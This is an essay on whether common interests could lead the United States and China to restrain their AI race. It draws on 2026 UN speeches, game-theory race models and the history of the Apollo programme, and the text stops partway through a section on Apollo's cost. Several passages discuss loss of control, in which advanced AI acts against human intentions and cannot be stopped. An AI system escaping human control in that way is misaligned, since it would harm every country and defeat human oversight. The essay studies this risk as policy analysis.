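# Can common human interests override national rivalry in AI? The evidence from Apollo, COVID-19 vaccines and other precedents

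## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring wealth and military power. Many researchers and company heads also regard it as a danger to every country. Those who claim that common human interests can override national rivalry in AI believe governments could put avoiding this danger, or gaining a shared benefit, ahead of competing with one another. They often argue from history, citing above all the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccines as times when humanity acted together. Opponents answer that one side will win the contest and that it matters greatly which one does.

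Diplomats at the United Nations heard both positions within two days in September 2026. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that it led China "by a lot" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). The next day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common safety standards. Amodei told the council that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." Altman said that countries that compete and sometimes disagree had come together before when they faced powerful new technologies, and added, "We believe this must be one of those times" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*, citing Bloomberg).

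Trump had put his view more briefly that month: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News quoted the line in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, alongside Senator Ted Cruz's remark that if there are to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so he partly denies the danger, but he also has a view about who should manage whatever danger there is. On 13 September he argued that winning would help to address the risks, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he told an interviewer that he did not mind guardrails but objected to rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express in *'China has no guardrails'*.

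Chinese leaders speak differently in public. President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later called on countries to keep it under human control. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that his government has also rejected calls to slow development, which it sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

### Terms and actors

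Transformative AI means AI that would change economies and the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental work. AI could transform an economy without being superintelligent, so the terms are not interchangeable. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has made them harder to keep distinct by using "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November that his country was "the world leader in superintelligence (SI)", by which he meant the AI industry that already exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott,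 a former American diplomat, notes that AGI has no agreed definition and may arrive as a gradual realisation rather than a milestone.

Superintelligence matters to the claim because of loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems might act against human intentions and be impossible to stop. This would hurt the country that won the race as well as the one that lost. If so, states have a common interest in the strict sense, meaning that they all prefer some other outcome to the one unrestrained competition would bring. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* makes the boldest version of this argument, that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. National rivalry, in which a state minds its rival's gains as well as its own losses, works against this common interest. A deal that makes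 both states safer can still look bad to one of them if it makes the other relatively stronger.

A government can also have an interest that it doesn't recognize. Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers believe AI is still a long way from improving itself beyond human control. They worry more about political and social disorder, and the companies are trying to catch up. A government that expects no crisis soon has little reason to try to prevent one, even if the crisis would hurt it as badly as everyone else.

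The question mainly concerns the United States and China because they have most of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. On those figures, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover about 90 percent of the capacity, and an agreement without China would leave out the only large rival to the United States. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in model performance. Chan describes the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the American companies cannot slow down by themselves.

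Those companies make AI harder to compare with past projects. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, observes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the US government planned and coordinated both the atomic bomb project and the Apollo Moon programme, whereas the leading AI researchers now work in a handful of commercial laboratories. A president who signed an agreement on AI would therefore have to make competing private firms comply with it. Altman and Amodei had both called for the industry to "pace the frontier" shortly before they spoke at the UN, and ABC News noted that both their companies had released new models since.

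AI firms have also helped shape how the rivalry is described. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American technology would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Some who make this argument no doubt believe it, as the article acknowledges. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments should not accept the argument from companies, saying "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of their own choices. If he is right, some of the apparent national rivalry is commercial, and a treaty that bound only governments would not address it.

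### Three versions of the claim

"Common interests can override rivalry" can mean at least three things, and a historical case that supports one of them may be useless for testing the others.

In the displacement version of the claim, the common interest replaces the rivalry, so the rivals stop competing over the matter and pursue the goal together. This is the natural reading of Amodei's plea to the Security Council that its members "put aside those differences". But he departed from it in an essay the same month, when he urged the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about "narratives of threat". It is possible to want both a joint effort against loss of control and a lead over China, but the rivalry remains in that case.

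In the weaker, limitation version of the claim, the rivals keep competing but agree to limit one danger. The Korea Times cites the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and writes, "It did not end the rivalry, nor did it intend to." *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Beijing Review, frames the problem in much the same way, as how the leading powers might compete and cooperate without sliding into permanent confrontation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would accept even less. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. This might lower the danger, though it hardly counts as cooperation.

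In the by-product version, rivalry itself produces something that everyone can use, so people gain from competition between states without anything overriding it. Trump made this argument to the Pacific leaders when he said that American SI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth for people all around the globe". In the same speech, he opposed any "globalist regulation".

The by-product version is easy to mistake for displacement. One country may land on the Moon or develop a vaccine to beat another, and the whole world may take pride in the landing or receive the vaccine, but that does not mean the world produced either one together.

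### Who cites which precedent

Writers have cited the space race in support of all three versions of the claim. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, has made the best-known case for it as a model of diplomacy. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, starts from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states declared the exploration of space "the province of all mankind" before anyone had walked on the Moon. She considers the treaty's narrowness a strength, because its drafters did not wait for perfect foresight. In a later collection of essays, which Computer Weekly covered in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she again presents the space race as a rivalry that diplomats turned into a framework of rules. She uses the language of common humanity, but she describes limitation, since the two powers agreed on rules while the race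 to the Moon went on. She also concedes that the drafters did not foresee private companies in space, which is an awkward gap in a model for AI, where private companies lead.

In Washington, Apollo mostly stands for American leadership. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme for AGI like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Apollo would be a better template for securing that leadership. By their figures, each project cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or some $100 billion in today's terms, but Apollo was public and civilian and spread its technology through the economy. They add that a peaceful, scientific framing would lower the risk of a militarised race with China, so the national programme they propose includes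 a little of the limitation version of the claim.

The US government has compared the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, to both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) called it "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". The executive order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* finds the choice of a bomb project over Apollo or the Human Genome Project telling. It may be, but here the Apollo comparison also meant a national mobilisation. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* says the administration's aims included restoring American technological leadership against China.

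The COVID-19 vaccine effort has been cited as a precedent both for outpacing China in AI and for pausing jointly with it. Laye admires the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American public-private vaccine partnership, and uses it as his model. He wants the government to set benchmarks, coordinate computing power and keep out foreign spies in order to build an AI that can do ten years of machine-learning research in one. In July 2025 he was certain that the right coordination would achieve this within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists "pandemic-era vaccine coordination" among the analogues for a worldwide pause, which governments would enforce by restricting access to the chips that train the largest models.

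In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral proposes comparing AI to the Human Genome Project instead of nuclear weapons. She thinks the nuclear comparison has encouraged states to stockpile resources and seek supremacy. In the genome project, laboratories in six countries, including China, sequenced human DNA and released the data within 24 hours. Her proposal is the closest of all these to displacement. She admits that her comparison is imperfect, since the genome project had a clear end and much of AI is already in circulation.

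Others keep the nuclear comparison but draw different lessons from it. Persuasion's essay cites non-proliferation as proof that statecraft can work amid great-power tension. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* invokes the urgency of the bomb project to bring competing companies together on safety. Rufo Guerreschi named his coalition after a failure, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. He hopes to succeed with a better method of making treaties. Most advocates instead pick cases that ended well, but successes alone cannot show how often such attempts fail.

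### Four tests

Because one event can serve such different arguments, each precedent needs the same questions put to it.

One test of a precedent is whether rivals took part. Allies cooperate all the time, so their cooperation is little evidence that rivals would. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares its preferred project with one led by the UN and finds its own more feasible but less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". A project without China might be worth having, but it would not show that a common interest had overcome the main rivalry.

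One test is whether any of the states gave up an advantage it could have kept. A state loses nothing by promising not to do something it never intended to do. For the 2024 nuclear statement, for instance, we would need to know whether either government had wanted to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

The third test is whether the common interest caused the cooperation. States also sign agreements for money, for prestige, or under pressure from a stronger state, and from outside the result can look the same. Suppose two hostile countries on either side of a strait run a lighthouse together for thirty years. The poorer country's cabinet papers later show that it joined only because a foreign bank made a large loan conditional on it. The case passes the first test because rivals took part, but it fails the third because the poorer country joined for the loan rather than for the safety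 of ships. It is therefore not evidence that a shared danger can lead rivals to cooperate, though it may show that payment can.

One test is whether the arrangement lasted under strain, such as a crisis, a change of leader or a technical breakthrough. Rivals agree most easily when relations are good and neither side sees a chance to pull ahead. This may be the hardest test for AI, because the strain would have no obvious end. Harding, Scott and Coral recommend rather different things, but all remark that AI has no finish line. A race to the Moon is over once someone has landed, and both sides can then relax. Rivals who agreed to hold back on AI would have to keep holding back, and each advance would renew the temptation to pull ahead.

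A case must pass all four tests to support the displacement version. It can support the limitation version with a weaker result on the second test, since rivals may benefit from ruling out a danger that neither wanted, provided the rule holds when one of them later changes its mind. The by-product version does not depend on the tests, because a purely national programme could fail all four and still benefit the world. Assessing that version requires finding out who received the benefit, how soon, and whether the country that owned the technology could have withheld it.

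## Why do rivals race when both would gain from restraint?

Two governments can agree that a slower, safer path would be better for both and still race, even if neither is foolish or malicious. Each controls only its own choice, and its best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game devised in 1950 by two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

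The United States and China can take the suspects' place in this model. Each can race towards superintelligence or hold back by developing AI more slowly and with more precautions. If only one races, it gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. An American president who expects China to hold back compares 4 with 3 and races. If he expects China to race, he compares 1 with 0 and still races. China's leaders reason in the same way, so both countries get 1 when they could have had 3. Promises to hold back would not help, since each country would gain by breaking its own.

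### What a shared danger does to the game

Those payoffs leave out any danger from the technology itself. Suppose racing can cause a catastrophe, such as loss of control, that leaves each side at −10 regardless of what it had won. Let p be the chance of this when one side races and q the chance when both do, and assume for now that there is no risk when both hold back.

A side that races alone now gets 4 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, an average of 4 − 14p. Joint restraint is still worth 3, so racing alone is better only if p is below 1/14, or about 7%. Above that, a government that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

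If a government expects its rival to race, holding back doesn't protect it from a catastrophe the rival causes. Restraint is therefore worth −10p, while joining the race is worth 1 − 11q. If p is 10%, restraint is worth −1, and racing is the better choice as long as q is below 2/11, or about 18%. The table gives one side's payoffs under several assumptions about the danger.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Kind of game |
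|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 5%, q = 8% | 3.3 | 3 | 0.12 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 10%, q = 15% | 2.6 | 3 | −0.65 | −1 | Assurance game |
| p = 10%, q = 25% | 2.6 | 3 | −1.75 | −1 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and competes if it doesn't. Political scientists often call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag together, but any of them may leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

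Crossing the 7% line makes an agreement possible but not necessarily likely, because each government still has to trust its rival to hold back. How much trust this takes depends on p and q. If p is 10% and q is 15%, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that its rival will. If p is 8% and q is 10%, the game is still an assurance game, but the required chance rises to about 85%.

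Restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does only if a second racer adds noticeably to the danger. If the risk of disaster with one racer (p) is 10%, the second must add about eight percentage points. If it adds nothing, so that the risk with two racers (q) equals p, joining the race remains the best reply to a racing rival at any risk short of certain disaster. A government in that position reasons that it may as well compete for the prize, since the danger exists anyway. If p is low and q is high, say 5% and 20%, each side wants to race alone but does better to back down once it sees more than a 30% chance that the other will race. This is the game of chicken, and both may race because each expects the other to give way.

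Each government acts on its own estimates of p and q, whatever the true values are. Suppose American leaders put p at 2% and q at 4%, while Chinese leaders put them at 10% and 15%. The Americans would then do better by racing, whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer joint restraint but can see that the Americans won't agree to it, and by their own estimates racing (−0.65) is better than holding back while the Americans race (−1). One complacent government is therefore enough to make both race, even if the worried one has the better estimate. Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax and Chinese policymakers, according to Chan, think it is far off, so both governments are probably still in the prisoner's dilemma.

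### The dispute over which game AI resembles

Writers on AI disagree about where the real situation falls. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the chance of catastrophe at which the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the example above, winning adds 1 compared with joint restraint and catastrophe takes away 13, so the threshold is 1/14.

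The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that no agreement could hold unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. Ash thinks superintelligence is different because building it and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and managed to control it. The post's answer is that the switching point depends on how winning compares with catastrophe and with mutual restraint, not on how bad it is to lose.

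That is correct, but Ash's worry still creates a problem of trust. If p is 10%, q is 15% and defeat is worth −5 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, the game is still an assurance game. But a government now needs to be about 92% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, up from 47%. Someone who thinks losing to China would be a disaster can therefore accept the post's whole argument and still refuse to sign an agreement without very good inspection.

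*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar dividing line in a different way. It assumes that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. The first to do so receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both proceed at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls from one half to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost, c, on both. Before that cost, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating alone. If this gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they face an assurance game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and the slower country's chance falls to a quarter, the gain is 2, so joint restraint is stable when c is above 2.

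In this model, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this equal cost among their simplifications. They also assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, but disagreement about these may be the largest obstacle in practice.

Other theorists see the race as closer to the assurance game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also implies that a race would bring a high risk of war and loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that existential risks which accumulate along the way could create conditions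 for cooperation. A model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, has two firms choosing how fast to advance under a common hazard. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The models mostly agree on the structure of the problem, but people disagree about what numbers to put into them because nobody has measured them.

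### The security dilemma

Governments that want only to be left alone can still distrust each other. Most political scientists start from the explanation Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce agreements, so a policy that works well if others cooperate may be disastrous if they don't. A state therefore arms itself as a precaution, which often makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response. The first state sees their weapons and concludes that its fears were justified. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still end up in competition and strained relations.

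Jervis thought the security dilemma was weaker when defence had the advantage over attack, because a state could then protect itself without threatening others. He thought it was also weaker when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of fortifications, for example, worries neighbours less than a tank division does, because fortifications can't be moved across a border.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same model may find software flaws for its owner to repair or to exploit in someone else's system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and expert assessments are imprecise and often wrong. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Some analysts fear that it could help to invent biological weapons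 or find the submarines that carry a country's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But fear of a first strike could by itself make governments quicker to act in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think talk of a race comes almost entirely from the American side. If they are right, American policy could start a race, because China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. Their evidence, as they acknowledge, is what China says and does in public, and a government with a hidden programme might look much the same. American policy is also inconsistent, since Washington talks of winning but has repeatedly loosened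 its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The security dilemma explains rivalry between states that would be content with safety. If one state wants dominance instead, reassurance no longer works, because that state sees its rival's restraint as an opportunity. Chinese officials who hear Americans speak of "global AI dominance" have to decide whether the United States wants safety or dominance, and American officials have the same difficulty judging China.

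### Relative gains

The payoffs above assume that each government cares only about its own result. Joseph Grieco objected to that assumption in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), a critique of theorists who expected international institutions to make cooperation easy. He argued that a state has to worry that its partner will become an enemy, so it may turn down a deal that benefits it if the partner would benefit more. In his formula, a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which the other state's payoff exceeds its own, where k measures how much the gap matters. The value of k rises when the two states have a history of hostility or are bargaining over something with military uses.

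His formula considerably weakens the case for restraint in the worked example. If k is 0.5, racing alone is worth 6 to the winner, which values its rival having nothing as well as its own 4. Joint restraint is still worth 3, because there is no gap between the two sides. Racing alone now beats joint restraint until p reaches 3/16, or about 19%, up from 7%. Two governments that dislike each other enough could agree that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind as the alternative, and on these numbers that choice would not be irrational.

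Duncan Snidal's reply to Grieco, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), showed that concern for relative gains is a strong obstacle to cooperation mainly when only two states matter. When there are more, a state that refuses a useful deal with one partner falls behind all the others, who go on making deals among themselves. This argument is encouraging for trade agreements but less so for AI, because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. That is close to the two-state case, in which Snidal thought Grieco was most nearly right.

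Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), may matter more for AI. In Powell's account, states care about relative gains when a rival could turn them into a successful attack, not for their own sake. If war would do little enough damage to be worth fighting, cooperation that leaves one side stronger becomes dangerous to the other. If war would be too destructive, the same two states can cooperate without minding who gets more. Nuclear weapons currently make any war between the United States and China likely to be very destructive. On Powell's reasoning, both should then be able to tolerate unequal gains from ordinary AI. That would change if either came to believe that superintelligence could disarm the other's nuclear forces, since a lead in AI could then be used in war. The argument over relative gains thus depends partly on whether a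 decisive advantage is possible, and Fearon and the people he criticises still disagree sharply about that.

### Not every common interest requires restraint

Even rivals can find it easy to serve a common interest, depending on who has to act. The economist Scott Barrett sorted such cases in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them.

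One state can supply some of these goods alone. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a single country with the right rockets could deflect it, and would have good reason to do so for its own sake. Other goods depend on the weakest contributor. A disease that survives in one country can spread again from there, however well the rest have done. In such cases each country has good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, so the incentives resemble the assurance game. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on everyone's combined effort, and every government is tempted to leave the expense to others. Finally, some goods require mutual restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons, and a state may have to give up an advantage to take part.

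Barrett's division helps explain why precedents for cooperation on AI vary so much in value. A country can develop a vaccine the world needs without trusting anyone, so its success cannot show that rivals would refrain from developing a weapon.

Reducing the danger from AI involves more than one of Barrett's types. A single country could discover a method for keeping advanced systems under control and give it away. No state gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think each has an incentive to share what it finds. They compare this with the American decision to give the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Getting everyone to apply the method is a weakest-contributor problem, since the least careful developer may determine the outcome. Pausing the development of more powerful systems is a mutual-restraint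 problem. Governments could make real progress on shared safety research and still be unable to agree on a pause, and they might even use the research to develop more powerful systems faster.

### Trading safety for speed

A government or company decides whether to race or hold back, and also how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second decision, and most later work starts from that model.

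In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

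In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of that reduction divided by μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s times e. But the reduction also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1.

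In the model, μ measures how much capability counts compared with skimping on safety. When μ is 1 and two teams have full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. These figures, which are not forecasts, show how quickly the danger changes with hostility and the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend mergers, joint projects and anything else that builds trust between the teams. A higher μ also lowers the risk in every version of the model.

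Less expectedly, they found that more information can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ set at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is about 33% when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that finds itself weak cuts corners. It rises to about 42% when everyone knows everything, because a leader cuts corners to stay ahead if it sees a close rival. If enmity is only 0.5 and capability matters little, public knowledge may be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to finish first in a large field.

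Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so they added a measure of how decisive a lead is. If decisiveness is 1, a state that leads by half a point wins about 62% of the time. If it is 10, the same lead wins more than 99% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety slightly then greatly improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise it reduces the danger, because states that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to compete. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes harmful when decisiveness rises above about 6.

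This complicates the advice that rivals should be open with each other. Openness is useful early on, when nobody knows which research will work, but in a close race near the end, both sides may learn from it that one more shortcut could win. Yet without some openness, neither side can check whether the other is keeping an agreement. The model doesn't include agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would have a different effect if it did.

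Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a state that thought it was behind and took risks to catch up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Participants in a laboratory race also chose unsafe development more often when they trailed, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). But fear of falling behind explains only part of the missile buildup, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it found out that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one historical example for each combination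 of information and gap, which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to test it.

They also consider what happens when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well. The danger goes up, because each state has less control over the final level of safety and so has less reason to do its share. This seems to contradict the worked example, where extra danger from a second racer made restraint the best choice. But in their model the second project takes over part of the responsibility without increasing the total, while in the example it adds a new danger to the existing one. Two laboratories that might each lose control of a superintelligence look more like the example. Even so, a danger won't necessarily discourage states merely because both of them contribute to it.

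### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these race models have a finish line and a winner, but AI competition may have neither. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the country in second place might benefit from the leader's work, perhaps more than the leader does, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. They add that the United States may care more about building the most advanced AI systems and China more about putting AI to use. Both countries could then get what they want, an outcome that race models with a single prize exclude by assumption.

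The states in the models also cannot attack each other. In reality, a government that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage might sabotage the rival's data centres or go to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues think this unlikely while superintelligence remains hypothetical, but they can imagine it if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. In most of the models, states cannot strike bargains either, but *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is self-enforcing under some conditions, because both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it.

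The most important omission for AI may be the companies. A game between two governments treats each country as a single player, but in the United States several firms race one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Suppose both governments hold back but their companies together still create a 5% chance of catastrophe. In the worked example, this lowers the value of joint restraint from 3 to 2.35, below the 2.6 that a government gets from racing alone when p is 10%. The assurance game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though neither government has changed its view of the other.

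## Was the Apollo programme a common effort?

The Moon race had a clear finish line, like the races in most of these models. Apollo, the American programme that won it, landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. The first two left a plaque with the words "We came in peace for all mankind", and many people remember the landing as something humanity did together. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers gave other reasons for going, in memos and on tape.

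### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to fly in space. Five days later CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose troops defeated them within three days. On 20 April, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, and whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost, which rocket fuels to favour and whether people were working 24 hours a day, but he asked nothing about what a flight might discover.

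In his *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, ruled out a race to launch a space laboratory because Soviet flights had shown that the Soviet Union could launch one. He thought a determined effort might win a race around the Moon. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun went further, giving the United States "an excellent chance" of landing people there first in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961). Neither side yet had a rocket that could carry people that far, so the Soviet lead mattered less.

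Johnson's reply was mostly about American prestige in the eyes of other countries. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) argued that these countries would side with whichever power they expected to be "the winner in the long run", and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space.

Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to Congress on 25 May 1961, when American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* attributes the decision to Gagarin's flight and, with less confidence, to the Bay of Pigs. The timing supports the first explanation, because before Gagarin flew, Kennedy had approved more money for a large rocket but no significant increase for Apollo.

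Kennedy was still giving the same reason in private eighteen months later. On 21 November 1962 he secretly recorded a meeting with James Webb, the head of NASA, about whether another $400 million or so would prevent a six-month delay to the Moon landing. Webb doubted that the money would save much time. He also resisted calling the landing NASA's top priority, because he wanted the United States to lead in space generally, including in science. Dwayne Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records Kennedy's reply: "This is, whether we like it or not, in a sense a race." Kennedy told Webb that weather and communications satellites could wait, and that without the contest they shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space".

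Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* cautions that Kennedy was referring mainly to the results of space science when he said this, rather than the whole space programme. That seems right, since he told Webb he would pay for such research more slowly, over five or ten years. Even on this reading, his reason for hurrying was to beat the Soviet Union.

At first, the Soviet Union had not clearly entered the race to the Moon. According to NASA, the Soviet government had not committed to a landing by late 1962 and did not believe that the Americans were serious. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country did not intend to race to the Moon. The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2022) shows in *International Cooperation during the Space Race* that American officials believed him. The Soviet leadership did approve a landing programme in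 1964, but all four launches of its giant Moon rocket failed. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of an AI race could similarly draw in a rival that had not been racing.

### Cost and public support

Webb had first told Congress that the lunar programme would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion, but by the November meeting he expected less than $20 billion. Dryden warned that practically every such project had doubled or tripled in cost. Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion. In 1966, its most expensive year, NASA accounted for a little over 4 percent of federal spending. Kennedy asked Webb why the government spent $7 million on making fresh water from salt water and $7 billion on space, and answered that only defence and the contest with the Soviet Union could justify it.

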